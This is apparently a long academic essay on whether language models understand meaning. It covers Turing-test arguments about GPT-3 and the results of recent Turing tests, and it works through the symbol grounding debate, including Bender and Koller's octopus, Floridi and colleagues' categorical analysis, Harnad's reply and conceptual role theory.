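A failure after a small change to the prompt is stronger evidence against understanding if the change leaves the task the same. The stray quotation mark turned a question into a line from a story, and a human writer asked to continue the web page from the same fragment might also have written a story. Removing a digit from a sum still leaves an addition problem, and a person who could add would change the answer. *Language Model Behavior* reports that models' answers to mathematical word problems vary with slight rewordings, whether or not these affect the solution, and that GPT-3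 did worse when a problem included irrelevant information. These failures are stronger evidence against GPT-3's understanding of arithmetic than the shoe dialogue is against its understanding of shoes.

Some of the best examples for Floridi and Chiriatti's side come from a 2020 blog post by Kevin Lacker, which Blunt discusses. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 answered three. It also named the New York Yankees as the winners of the 2023 World Series, which was three years away. A person would have rejected both questions. But when the prompt included example answers such as "I don't know" or "That doesn't make sense", GPT-3 used them too, often in the right places. It apparently had some ability to separate sense from nonsense, but didn't show it when given a plain list of questions.

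Critics could reply that anyone who tries enough prompts will find one that works. Sobieszek and Price think a model is unlikely to give the right answer by accident, so a prompt that works shows that the model has learned the relevant connection. They concede that users may be unable to make it use that connection reliably. Their argument is convincing for long answers, such as a working computer program. It is much weaker for "one", which must be among the most common answers to questions that begin with "how many". The re-prompted shoe question shows that Floridi and Chiriatti hadn't established a failure. To establish a success, someone would have to fix the wording in advance, ask many questions of the same kind and compare the answers with people's.

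Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, gave a better example than the shoe. He asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, who must be Laura. He calls the reply "kindly idiotic" and takes it to illustrate the limits of a mechanism that processes text statistically without understanding any of it. Unlike GPT-3, ChatGPT had been fine-tuned to answer questions, so it is harder to object that it was doing something other than answering. The question also has only one right answer, and the name is given in the question.

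But it is only one question, and some people would stumble over it too because it sounds like a riddle. Floridi remarks in passing that he should perhaps write "was" instead of "is", since most such errors are like zero-day exploits, security flaws that developers have not yet had a chance to fix. If the errors keep disappearing, each one is evidence about one version of one model. Floridi's more general point is that these models are brittle, meaning that they fail suddenly and completely. That claim is about a pattern of errors, so it could remain true even after developers had fixed every example in his paper.

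### How much does an answer reveal?

Floridi and Chiriatti call a question reversible if its answer may reveal that a machine gave it, and irreversible otherwise. Blunt argues that their example of the mowed lawn requires inference "with full certainty", which observation never provides. By that standard, hardly anything outside logic and mathematics would be reversible.

Sobieszek and Price replace the sharp division with a matter of degree. They borrow from item response theory, which psychologists use to infer hidden traits from people's answers to questionnaires. Here the hidden trait is whether the respondent is human. Let *a* be the chance that a human would give a certain answer and *b* the chance that a machine would. If the respondent is equally likely to be either before the question, Bayes' theorem gives:

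P(human | answer) = 0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.5*b*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose that 90% of people and 30% of machines would answer "one" to the shoe question. The probability that a respondent who answers "one" is human is then 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. If 5% of people and 95% of machines get an obscure trivia question right, a correct answer lowers the probability to 0.05/1.00, or 0.05. The table adds two more cases, and all its percentages are invented.

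| Question | Answer | Humans who give it | Machines that give it | P(human) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many feet fit in a shoe? | One | 90% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Obscure trivia | Correct | 5% | 95% | 0.05 |
| x + 40000 = 100000 | 50000 | 1% | 49% | 0.02 |
| Do you like ice cream? | Yes | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

We can compare whole questions by averaging over the possible answers. If we only distinguish one particular answer from all others, the probability moves away from 0.5 by an average of half the difference between *a* and *b*, which is 0.30 for the shoe question and 0.45 for the trivia question. In this example, the trivia question is better for identifying the machine, although Floridi and Chiriatti classed factual questions as irreversible.

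Arithmetic can be revealing for a similar reason. People and GPT-3 make different mistakes. The zeros in x + 40000 = 100000 make it easy for a person, so the answer 50000 suggests a machine. The equation may have been a better Turing test than the shoe question. Even yes-or-no questions can help. Sobieszek and Price recall Salvador Dalí's 1957 appearance on the television show *What's My Line?*, where blindfolded panelists tried to guess who he was. He said yes to so many questions, including whether he was a leading man and whether he had anything to do with sports, that one panelist checked whether he was human.

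These calculations show that an answer can reveal a machine without revealing any lack of understanding. Floridi and Chiriatti did not separate the two. In the trivia example, the machine can be identified because its answers show too much knowledge. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of their 2025 study, provides some experimental support for this. Interrogators tended to be most accurate when they gave reasons such as a respondent's ignorance of something that any AI should know.

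The values of *a* and *b* also depend on the instructions the machine receives. Sobieszek and Price expected trivia to keep working as a test unless developers deliberately limited what a model appears to remember. A prompt can now do this. In Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish experiment, the prompt told the model that it didn't know everything and could forget details. An answer may also contain information that human judges miss. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* compares Japanese texts by people and by seven language models. Statistical analysis of style could identify the machine texts, but readers recognized the human texts as human only 31.5% of the time.

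### Turing tests since 2025

In Jones and Bergen's three-party game, someone guessing at random would choose the machine half the time. To check that interrogators were doing better than guessing, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. After 1,023 games of up to five minutes, they ran another 396 games of 15 minutes to answer the objection that five minutes is too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5.

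Segersven and Henttonen addressed a different objection, that the researchers' elaborate prompts deserve some of the credit. They described the experiment to the model and had it write its own role prompt, adding only an instruction about the length of its answers. There was no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. In the 23 rounds where they did, they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6.

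Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) report the main opposing result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, with no time limit, and 36 of 37 interrogators identified it. As a benchmark, they also ran Turing's original game, with a man in the machine's place, and interrogators were right in only 16 of those 37 games.

| Study | System | Time limit | Judges who took it for the human |
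| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| | GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
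| | ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | None | 44% (8% undecided) |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 3% |

Short time limits seem unlikely to be the main reason other researchers' models passed, although Temtsin and colleagues suggest they may explain it. In their own test, the length of a game didn't predict whether interrogators were right. GPT-5 also passed in 15 minutes, and ChatGPT 5.2 passed with no time limit. The model and the prompt are more likely explanations. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language, whereas the successful personas wrote casually. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, even though it is newer than GPT-4-Turbo.

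So some current models pass the Turing test with a suitable prompt but may fail without one. Even Blunt agrees that GPT-3 itself would fail if someone used it as a chatbot. Passing is also less demanding than it sounds. Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and mostly made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

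### What is left of the two arguments?

In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: anything that passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models are "stochastic parrots" that do not think. The phrase comes from critics who hold that these models stitch together language without reference to meaning. Temtsin and colleagues dispute that the models pass. Floridi and Chiriatti had already denied that passing is enough for thinking, so the new Turing test results don't contradict them.

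The results overturn the argument from the tests. For GPT-3, the argument depended on reading the shoe dialogue as a failed answer, but GPT-3 was continuing a story. It also depended on taking that one question as representative of all questions about meaning and context. GPT-3 may still have understood nothing, but the three tests don't show that. The argument doesn't apply to current models, because the failures it relied on have largely disappeared.

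The argument from the mechanism survives, although the arithmetic results cast some doubt on its first premise, that GPT-3 produces text solely by associating words. If this means recalling which words have appeared together, it is hard to reconcile with a score of 80% on sums when searches of the training data found almost none of them. Defenders could broaden "association" to cover any calculation that a network learns from text. Sobieszek and Price argue that such learning captures regularities of meaning as well as grammar. But broadening the first premise makes it harder to defend the second, that using associations is never understanding, however good the text. Defenders would then have to explain what a system lacks if it can work out new sums, or prove new theorems, from what it learned by reading, perhaps contact with the things that the words are about.

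## Does meaning require contact with the world?

Many critics of language models hold that nothing can learn what words mean from text alone, because text doesn't contain the things the words are about. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) calls this the most commonly accepted view of text-only models, although van Duijn and colleagues describe the field as deeply divided. If the critics are right, their view can provide the support that was missing from Floridi and Chiriatti's argument from GPT-3's mechanism.

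### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known version of this view appeared in July 2020, soon after GPT-3, and was aimed at earlier models such as BERT and GPT-2. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intentions, the things speakers want to get across. This relation is a set M ⊆ E × I, whose members are pairs (*e*, *i*) of an expression and an intention it can convey. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*.

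Listeners work out what a speaker intends by combining conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every context, with what they know about the speaker and the situation. Someone who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to realize that a "China trip" is a person who has just been to China. Intentions are usually about something outside language, as "Open the window!" is about a window. A model trained only on text has access only to the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that it can learn neither what speakers intend nor what words conventionally mean.

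Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A as if it were B. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say this after similar messages, and A takes it as a sensible answer. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O has no idea what A is talking about. When Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

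The story is meant to show that O hasn't learned what the words mean and that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose this. The second claim looks less plausible now that chat assistants can give reasonable advice about bears and sticks. These assistants aren't a fair test of the argument, since their training goes beyond text prediction, but their success suggests that O may have failed because it lacked information that more varied text would have supplied. A and B had never discussed bears, while the web is full of advice about them.

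Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because O can listen for as long as it likes. They argue that people keep having new things to say, so O would need to memorize infinitely many exchanges. But a learner can do more than memorize. GPT-3, for example, solved sums that were almost all missing from its training data. In a later version of the story, quoted in the blog post *trip to library* (2025), Bender asks readers who know no Thai to imagine having all the unillustrated books in the National Library of Thailand. This version deals with the complaint that the octopus heard too little, and it resembles Harnad's Chinese dictionary example.

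Bender and Koller also make an argument that doesn't depend on predicting how well models will perform. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's inputs and outputs, and someone then asks it to run a program. Or suppose it trains on English text and on a separate pile of unlabeled photographs, and someone asks how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and their point is that they are unfair because the training data doesn't connect the code or text to what it is about.

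Bender and Koller's definition guarantees that text contains no intentions, but it doesn't rule out inferring intentions from text. Astronomers can work out what a distant star is made of without a sample, because its light depends on its composition. Text similarly depends on what people mean and on the world they describe. Bender and Koller accept that models learn "some reflection of meaning", but consider it hopeless to reconstruct intentions from this without a way to test guesses against the world.

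Their main evidence comes from children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German, and infants in English-speaking families learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a visiting speaker talked to them, but not when they heard Mandarin on television or radio. These findings are about how children learn, and a better statistical learner might extract more from the same input. Television also shows pictures with the speech, so the children who watched it had more than form and still didn't learn. They lacked interaction with another person, which is different from contact with the objects that words refer to.

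Bender and Koller name one result that would seem to contradict their view. Some translation systems train on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is the decoupling Floridi describes, and if they can always draw that conclusion, it's hard to see which success at a language task could count against their view.

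Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than people often assume, because they use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict text. They allow that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, from conversations marked as successful or unsuccessful, or from examples that label how two passages are related. So their argument covers GPT-3 as a base model, but it doesn't straightforwardly cover an assistant also trained on images or human judgments.

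### What a perfect learner could get from text

Programmers often write small tests into their code. The line "x = 3; assert x == 3" sets x to 3 and then checks that x equals 3. Programmers usually expect these checks to pass, so a reader who knew nothing about the language could use them to work out what its expressions mean. Ordinary sentences can give similar clues. A reader can learn from "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" that the two descriptions refer to the same animal.

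In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a perfect learner could learn from these clues. They let it consult an "oracle" that answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more help than any real text would give. The learner uses the answers to assign a representation to each expression. Merrill and colleagues say it emulates the meaning of the language if a second program, which can't consult the oracle, can always tell from the representations whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

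Emulation is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property they call strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the target, and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the order becomes the target's representation. In a language of simple sums, the search stops at "8" for both "2+6" and "4+4", so they get the same representation. The learner finds out which expressions have the same value, but not what that value is.

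Variables and pronouns break strong transparency because their values change with context. Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation can be impossible for languages that lack strong transparency. Their example is a family of languages based on Python. Each program checks whether a number *n*, written in the program, is less than a constant M, and prints the result. M is fixed for each language, but its value never appears in the text and may be infinite. The learner must represent the check so that a separate program can tell when the check has the same value as True.

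Suppose the learner asks the oracle about *n* = 5, 90 and 1,000, and each time the check matches True. M could be infinite, in which case the two always match, or it could be 1,001, in which case they stop matching at *n* = 1,001. The learner receives the same answers in both cases, so it produces the same representations, which must be wrong in one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because if the largest number the learner asks about is *n*_q, then M = *n*_q + 1 would give the same answers as an infinite M.

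The proof depends on requiring the learner to stop after finitely many questions and never make a mistake, however large *n* is. If *n* can't exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find where the check stops being true. In the proof, the value of an expression also depends only on the surrounding text, whereas a word like "that" may depend on what the speaker is pointing at. Merrill and colleagues expect this to make ordinary language harder to learn from text, but they say they have proved nothing about it.

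The theorem also gives Bender and Koller less support than it appears to. Suppose a learner could run the programs and watch what they print. Each run would reveal whether the check is true for one value of *n*, which is exactly what the oracle reveals, so this learner couldn't tell an infinite M from a very large one either. Merrill and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it suggests that the obstacle is the finite amount of evidence, and contact with the world wouldn't remove it. They do add that if meaning is simply a matter of identifying real objects, a system without grounding can't grasp it, but that follows from the definition alone.

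### Two routes from a question to an answer

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) compare how a person and a language model get from a question to claims about the world. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them. The arrows in their analysis are relations, which can link one input to several outputs. This suits language models because one prompt can produce many outputs and one output can have several readings.

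Both routes start from *h*, a person's situation, which includes what the person already knows and wants to find out.

| Human route | Model route |
| --- | --- |
| The person consults relevant texts | The person writes a prompt, which becomes tokens |
| The person interprets the texts | The trained model produces an output |
| | A reader interprets the output |
| Result: P_human(*h*) | Result: P_AI(*h*) |

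Both results are sets of propositions. A proposition is itself a set of possible worlds, namely those in which it is true, so "Paris is the capital of France" is the set of all the worlds where Paris is the capital. P_human(*h*) contains the propositions that a suitably idealized person could draw from reliable texts, and serves as the benchmark. The model's answer is sound if everything in it is also in the benchmark:

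P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

A hallucination is any proposition in P_AI(*h*) that is missing from P_human(*h*).

In their example, a user named Alice asks for the main inputs to photosynthesis. The human route gives {light, CO2, water}. If the model answers "light and CO2", the answer is sound because both items are in the human set, but incomplete because it omits water. If the model answers "light, CO2 and soil", the answer is unsound because soil isn't in the human set, even though the other two items are right.

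Under this definition, inventing a claim counts as hallucination but omitting one does not. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, it would have been hallucinating even if it had also stated the real one. A refusal to answer gives the empty set, which is a subset of every set and therefore always sound, so a model that refused every question would never hallucinate.

The framework also covers ambiguous prompts. Suppose two people type "What is the capital of Georgia?", one thinking of the country and the other of the US state. To be sure its answer is sound for either person, the model may assert only what belongs to both of their human sets. Neither "Tbilisi" nor "Atlanta" is in both, so the model should not assert either until it finds out which Georgia the person means.

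### A true answer that no text contains

A model that repeats a mistake from the human texts is still sound, even though what it says is false. A true answer can also count as a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a customer-support chatbot at the payments company Klarna that correctly answered a question about Python programming, although nothing in the company's support material backed up the answer.

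This definition gives odd results for discoveries. Suppose a model examines telescope images and reports a real comet that nobody else has noticed, so no text mentions it. Under the definition, the report is a hallucination until an astronomer publishes the same finding, even though publication changes neither the model nor the comet.

Floridi and colleagues don't discuss discoveries, but their paper contains two possible answers. First, they use "hallucination" to mean a claim without support, which may turn out to be true by another standard, and they chose to measure models against a human benchmark instead of absolute truth. Second, they treat the results of searches, databases and other tools as further content. The telescope images would then be available to both routes, and an idealized person who studied them could have found the comet too.

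The second answer works for the comet, but it makes the benchmark much harder to use. P_human(*h*) would now include whatever an ideal reasoner could work out from the available material, and nobody can look that up. For example, before the AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP were released, no text contained the result, yet a perfect reasoner could have derived it from what mathematicians already knew. Floridi and colleagues also adopt the standard account of possible worlds, on which a mathematical truth holds in every world. "VP ≠ VNP" and "2 + 2 = 4" are therefore the same set of worlds, so the framework can't distinguish a major new theorem from simple arithmetic.

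The definition works best when trusted sources already contain the answer, as with a question about a refund policy. We can use it to check whether a model's answer has support, but it is little help in judging whether the model understands what the answer is about.

### Why Floridi and colleagues think models lack grounding

To deal with grounding, Floridi and colleagues add one more arrow to their diagram. It runs from the person straight to the world and represents experience, such as seeing that snow is white. The model route has no such arrow. They distinguish three kinds of grounding that people have and models, in their view, lack:

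- Perceptual grounding comes from dealing with things through the senses and the body. People who understand "grasp" know what it is like to close their fingers around an object.
- Causal-informational grounding is a reliable flow of information from the world to whatever represents it.
- Normative-social grounding comes from taking part in a community where speakers owe each other reasons. If Alice says that snow is white, other people can ask her to justify it and hold her responsible if she is wrong.

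The people who write texts have all three, so the texts are already meaningful when a model trains on them. The model finds patterns in how people describe the world. According to Floridi and colleagues, it learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but not that Paris is the capital of France.

Floridi and colleagues explain the difference using an idea from the logician Alfred Tarski. The sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The first half of that statement mentions a sentence, and the second half is about snow. Moving from the first to the second is called disquotation, and people do it whenever they use a sentence to make a claim. Floridi and colleagues argue that a model never disquotes. It only does "re-quotation", rearranging quoted material into new and plausible combinations, which readers then take as claims about the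 world.

Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. In their view, models can work without grounding of their own because they use text written by people who had it. The 2020 commentary didn't explain where a model's "semantic artefacts" get their meaning. On this account, it comes from the people who wrote the training text and those who read the output. Floridi and colleagues reject Piantadosi and Hill's proposal that relations among a model's internal states could give those states meaning. They also reject Gubelmann's proposal that models take part in the rule-governed use of language.

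### What the diagram assumes

The diagram doesn't prove any of this. Floridi and colleagues assumed it when they drew no experience arrow for the model and assigned interpretation to a human reader. The two propositions they prove are about soundness and knowledge, and neither shows that a model lacks grounding. They acknowledge that the experience arrow plays a mainly conceptual role and has no part in their analysis of hallucinations. Someone who believed that models interpret their own outputs could add an arrow for that, and the definition of soundness would still work.

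The human route doesn't include the experience arrow either. A person who has never been to France and looks up its capital gets from the question to the answer entirely through text. But this person has seen other cities and can use that experience to understand the text. The case for treating the model differently therefore has to rest on the discussion of grounding, not on the mathematics.

That case is strong for perceptual grounding, at least for GPT-3, which had no senses. It is weaker for causal-informational grounding. Floridi and colleagues say that one way a person's idea of Paris becomes connected to the city is through reading documents by grounded authors. A model's parameters also depend on such documents, so information does flow from the world to the model, though indirectly. If France moved its capital to Lyon, people would write different sentences, and models trained on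 them would give different answers.

Floridi and colleagues reply that any such connection is parasitic, since it exists only because people made the first link. But most people's connection to Napoleon also exists only because other people made the first link. A second-hand connection can still be a connection, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for some of the internal states of language models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also suggests that the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way, may be all that grounding requires, but it does not argue for this in detail, citing a lack of space.

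Researchers can partly investigate whether interpretation happens inside a system or only in its audience. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) propose an audit that distinguishes the two. If the evaluator supplies the rule that turns a system's internal states into meanings, the audit treats the rule as part of the measuring instrument and doesn't credit the system with it. The audit also tests whether a mechanism contributes to the system's success by comparing performance with the mechanism on and off. In a toy grid world, an agent interpreted individual symbols accurately but failed on a combination that the researchers had held back, even though combining its own interpretations of the parts by the stated rule would have given the right result.

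Quigley and Maynard also disagree with Floridi and colleagues about what counts as borrowed. They count a mechanism as the system's own if the system learned it, even from examples or a teacher's outputs, whereas Floridi and colleagues would call it parasitic. Passing the audit wouldn't settle the dispute because, as Quigley and Maynard accept, it may only show that the system conforms to meanings an analyst chose. But it would provide evidence about a particular system, in place of someone's decision to leave out an arrow.

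### Cameras, robots and tools

Later models often train on images, and some control robots. Floridi and colleagues think this makes no difference in principle. They write that a photograph of a coffee cup is a representation people made with a device, so a model that connects "cup" with such photographs is matching one representation to another. They treat a robot's sensor data and the output of the web searches and databases that agents use the same way, as additional content. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly concludes that neither training on several kinds of data nor looking up documents had closed the gap by early 2026.

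This is convincing for tools that return text, because a search engine gives a model more of what it already had. It is less convincing for a camera mounted on a robot. Floridi and colleagues define content as something people have written, but nobody wrote the camera's signal, which depends on what is in front of the lens. If the robot knocks over a cup, the next image shows a spilled drink, whether or not anyone has ever described one.

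Human senses also deliver signals. When someone looks at a cup, light strikes the retina and the brain receives only patterns of nerve impulses. If processing signals were enough to cut a robot off from the world, it would cut people off too. Floridi and colleagues therefore need a relevant difference between robots and people. They say that human perception is continuous and dynamic, is integrated with action, and takes place in a social setting. They also cite a 2024 study by Jones, Bergen and Trott, which found that models trained on images were sensitive to some features of pictures but differed from people on others, such as what one can do with an object.

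Most of these are differences of degree, and engineers can reduce them. Floridi and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a model predicted the right word better when it was given a matching scene, by more than word co-occurrence alone would explain. Wu and colleagues traced this effect to particular attention mechanisms, and disabling some of them made the model's predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues describe the result as a more complex form of circumvention, but they could probably describe any finding about a camera-equipped model that way.

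Floridi and colleagues draw one distinction between robots and people that isn't a matter of degree. They say that robots process representations "rather than having the kind of experiential access" that people have. If this means conscious experience, then a robot without consciousness can't ground its words, however well it handles objects such as cups. But that would turn a problem about what words refer to into one about consciousness, and it would need a separate argument. Floridi and colleagues also say it remains contentious whether a sufficiently sophisticated robot could one day have genuine grounding.

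Floridi used to require much less for meaning. Taddeo and Floridi (2007), in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, described a simple robot that they thought could ground its own symbols. It moves around a laboratory and has a light sensor on each side. One part of the robot acts on its surroundings, and each kind of action, such as turning left, puts that part in a particular internal state. Another part reads the state, picks an arbitrary symbol for it, and stores the pair. When a similar state recurs, the robot uses the same symbol, which becomes a name for the action that produced the state.

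Under Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantic commitment condition, a solution to the symbol grounding problem may not start with built-in meanings or get them from anyone who already understands language. They argued that robots could meet this condition if populations of them evolved in an environment that rewarded stable pairings of symbols and states.

The 2025 paper cites this work but doesn't explain why light sensors were enough then but robots with cameras are not enough now. The older rule may best explain this. A robot that runs on a language model begins with words that already have meanings for people, whereas the robot of 2007 begins with blank symbols. The language model would break the rule however good its sensors were. But children also learn words from people who already understand them. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* objects that the rule seems to exclude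 even a species developing symbols over generations, because that involves innate abilities and outside help. A rule this strict addresses how meaning might arise from nothing, but it doesn't settle whether a robot that learned "cup" from people, and now picks up cups on request, is using the word without grounding.

### Harnad's reply

Harnad, whose 1990 paper posed the grounding problem, answered within days in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025). He agrees that language models lack grounding but calls what they do cheating rather than "circumventing". Turing didn't anticipate a machine with access to nearly everything people have written, and Harnad thinks Turing would have dismissed its success as the work of a superhuman set of crib notes. Crib notes spoil a test of how people manage to use language, which is what Harnad wants to explain, but they matter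 less to someone who only wants to know whether the answers are good.

Harnad's more important objection is that the experience arrow leaves out action. He thinks a learner must do things with objects, not just receive input from them and name them, and must find out from the results whether it did the right thing with the right kind of object. Someone might learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones this way (not his example). Through trial and error, the learner comes to detect the features that distinguish one category from another. Harnad calls this direct grounding and thinks that once a learner has grounded a category this way, attaching a word to it is trivial.

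Indirect grounding is learning from definitions, as in Harnad's 1990 zebra example. He estimates that as few as 1,000 directly grounded words could be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. He doesn't regard people who learn this way as parasites, because they build on grounding of their own. The two-route diagram left out this difference between the person and the model, which both learn from text, though only the person also has words that didn't come from it.

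The person or machine that produces a definition doesn't need any grounding. Readers can learn new words from a dictionary even though it understands nothing. Harnad accepts that a person, or a robot with enough grounded words of its own, can learn new words from a language model in the same way.

Harnad thinks a robot could have what a language model lacks. His standard is a robotic version of Turing's test, like the one he proposed in 1990. He also describes a less demanding threshold, which is to have learned enough categories through action to define the rest. Engineers could test for this by counting the categories a robot has learned by handling things, then checking whether it can use a definition built from the names of those categories to pick out an object it has never seen.

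Harnad's robot has to sense and act, but it doesn't have to feel anything. He treats whether it feels as a separate problem, and calls "experience" a weasel word in an exchange with the chatbot Claude that he published with the reply. He therefore disagrees with Floridi and colleagues if their "experiential access" means consciousness. His position is easier to defend on the narrower problem of what words refer to, because he can say what the robot would have to do and why it would help.

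Harnad's insistence on action is more doubtful. If someone paralyzed from birth had watched other people handle cups and had been corrected after using the wrong word, few of us would say they didn't know what "cup" meant. Harnad could answer that moving one's eyes and communicating are also actions, but then a camera that can turn and has someone to correct its mistakes might come close to meeting his requirement.

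In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) questions whether thinking requires senses. He considers "pure thinkers", imaginary beings that think but have never perceived anything, and argues that their thoughts could still be true or false. Inference, rather than perception, would ground these thoughts. Mathematics is the most plausible subject for such a being, since reasoning about prime numbers doesn't require seeing or touching them. Physical objects such as cups and bears are harder, because a pure thinker might know a lot about how the concept of a bear relates to other concepts and still be unable to recognize a bear.

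## Can meaning come from relations among words and from their use?

People can think about prime numbers without perceiving them, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that concepts such as justice and quarks have no direct grounding in perception either. They also report a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Two families of theory explain how that might be possible. In one, meaning comes from the relations between concepts, and in the other, it comes from how a community uses its words.

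### Conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that meaning depends on reference. People can reason about where a king of San Francisco would live, although there isn't one. People once used the names "the morning star" and "the evening star" without knowing that both refer to Venus. Reference seems secondary even for ordinary objects such as postage stamps. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. Nobody has thought through all these cases in advance, but we would still call these things stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters to have the letters delivered.

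According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. The equation *f* = *ma* similarly relates force, mass and acceleration. Most people can't say what forces ultimately are, but they can still think meaningfully about the equation. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts but not others. They don't claim that language models have everything people have.

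If meaning consists of relations among internal states, we can't tell whether a model has it from its architecture, its training data or the fact that it was trained to predict text. We have to examine how its states relate to each other, a step missing from Floridi and Chiriatti's argument from the mechanism. But the theory doesn't guarantee that models have meanings. Before training, GPT-3 had the same architecture but random parameters, so its states stood in no useful relations.

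Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal conceptual roles because people's conceptual roles produced the text, much as the moon's motion can reveal gravity. They also cite AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes. It never saw a zinc ion in training, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. So a network can infer something missing from its data if the data depend on it, though a chemist has to identify the missing ion as zinc.

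### What the relations leave open

Suppose a learner knows nothing about the words "north", "south", "east" and "west" except which inferences people make with them:

- If A is north of B, then B is south of A.
- If A is east of B, then B is west of A.
- If A is north of B and B is north of C, then A is north of C, and likewise for the other three words.
- Knowing that A is north of B doesn't tell you whether A is east or west of B.

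This is enough for some real reasoning. If the church is north of the school and the school is north of the mill, the learner can work out that the mill is south of the church. It also knows that the words form two independent pairs of opposites, but it doesn't know which physical direction each word refers to.

There are 24 ways to match four words with four directions. The inferences allow "north" to be any of the four, but "south" must then be the opposite direction. "East" can be either of the remaining two, and "west" takes the last. That leaves 4 × 2 = 8 possibilities, and the inferences are equally valid for all of them. They don't even show that the words are about directions:

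| Word | Usual meaning | After a quarter turn | Age and wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| north of | north of | east of | older than |
| south of | south of | west of | younger than |
| east of | east of | south of | richer than |
| west of | west of | north of | poorer than |

This example illustrates the standing objection to conceptual role theory, that the same structure of relations can fit more than one set of things. More text helps narrow the possibilities. "The sun rises in the east" rules out age and wealth and leaves two of the eight directional readings, but only for a learner who already knows what "sun" and "rises" mean. Each new sentence adds words whose meanings the learner must also work out. Piantadosi and Hill write that having the right relations lets you determine what a word refers to, but in this example the relations only reduce the number of candidates.

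This matters less when there is more text, because anyone who rotated the compass in a large body of English would also have to reinterpret sunsets, climates and the location of Canada. A critic can always do this in principle, by swapping every object for a stand-in and adjusting every word to match, but very little information from outside the text would be enough to rule such readings out. For example, pointing out north and east to the learner would reduce the eight directional readings to one. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which models needed only a few grounded examples to match their word relations to the real ones. Their theory therefore works well for "prime number", whose meaning may consist entirely of relations, and less well for "north" and "bear", whose meanings also depend on a connection to the world.

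Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises the more radical worry that representations only relate to other representations. On this view, an internal state that supposedly carries information about cats connects to a description of cats rather than to cats. But this worry, like the complaint that robots only process representations, would imply that people's representations don't connect to the world either.

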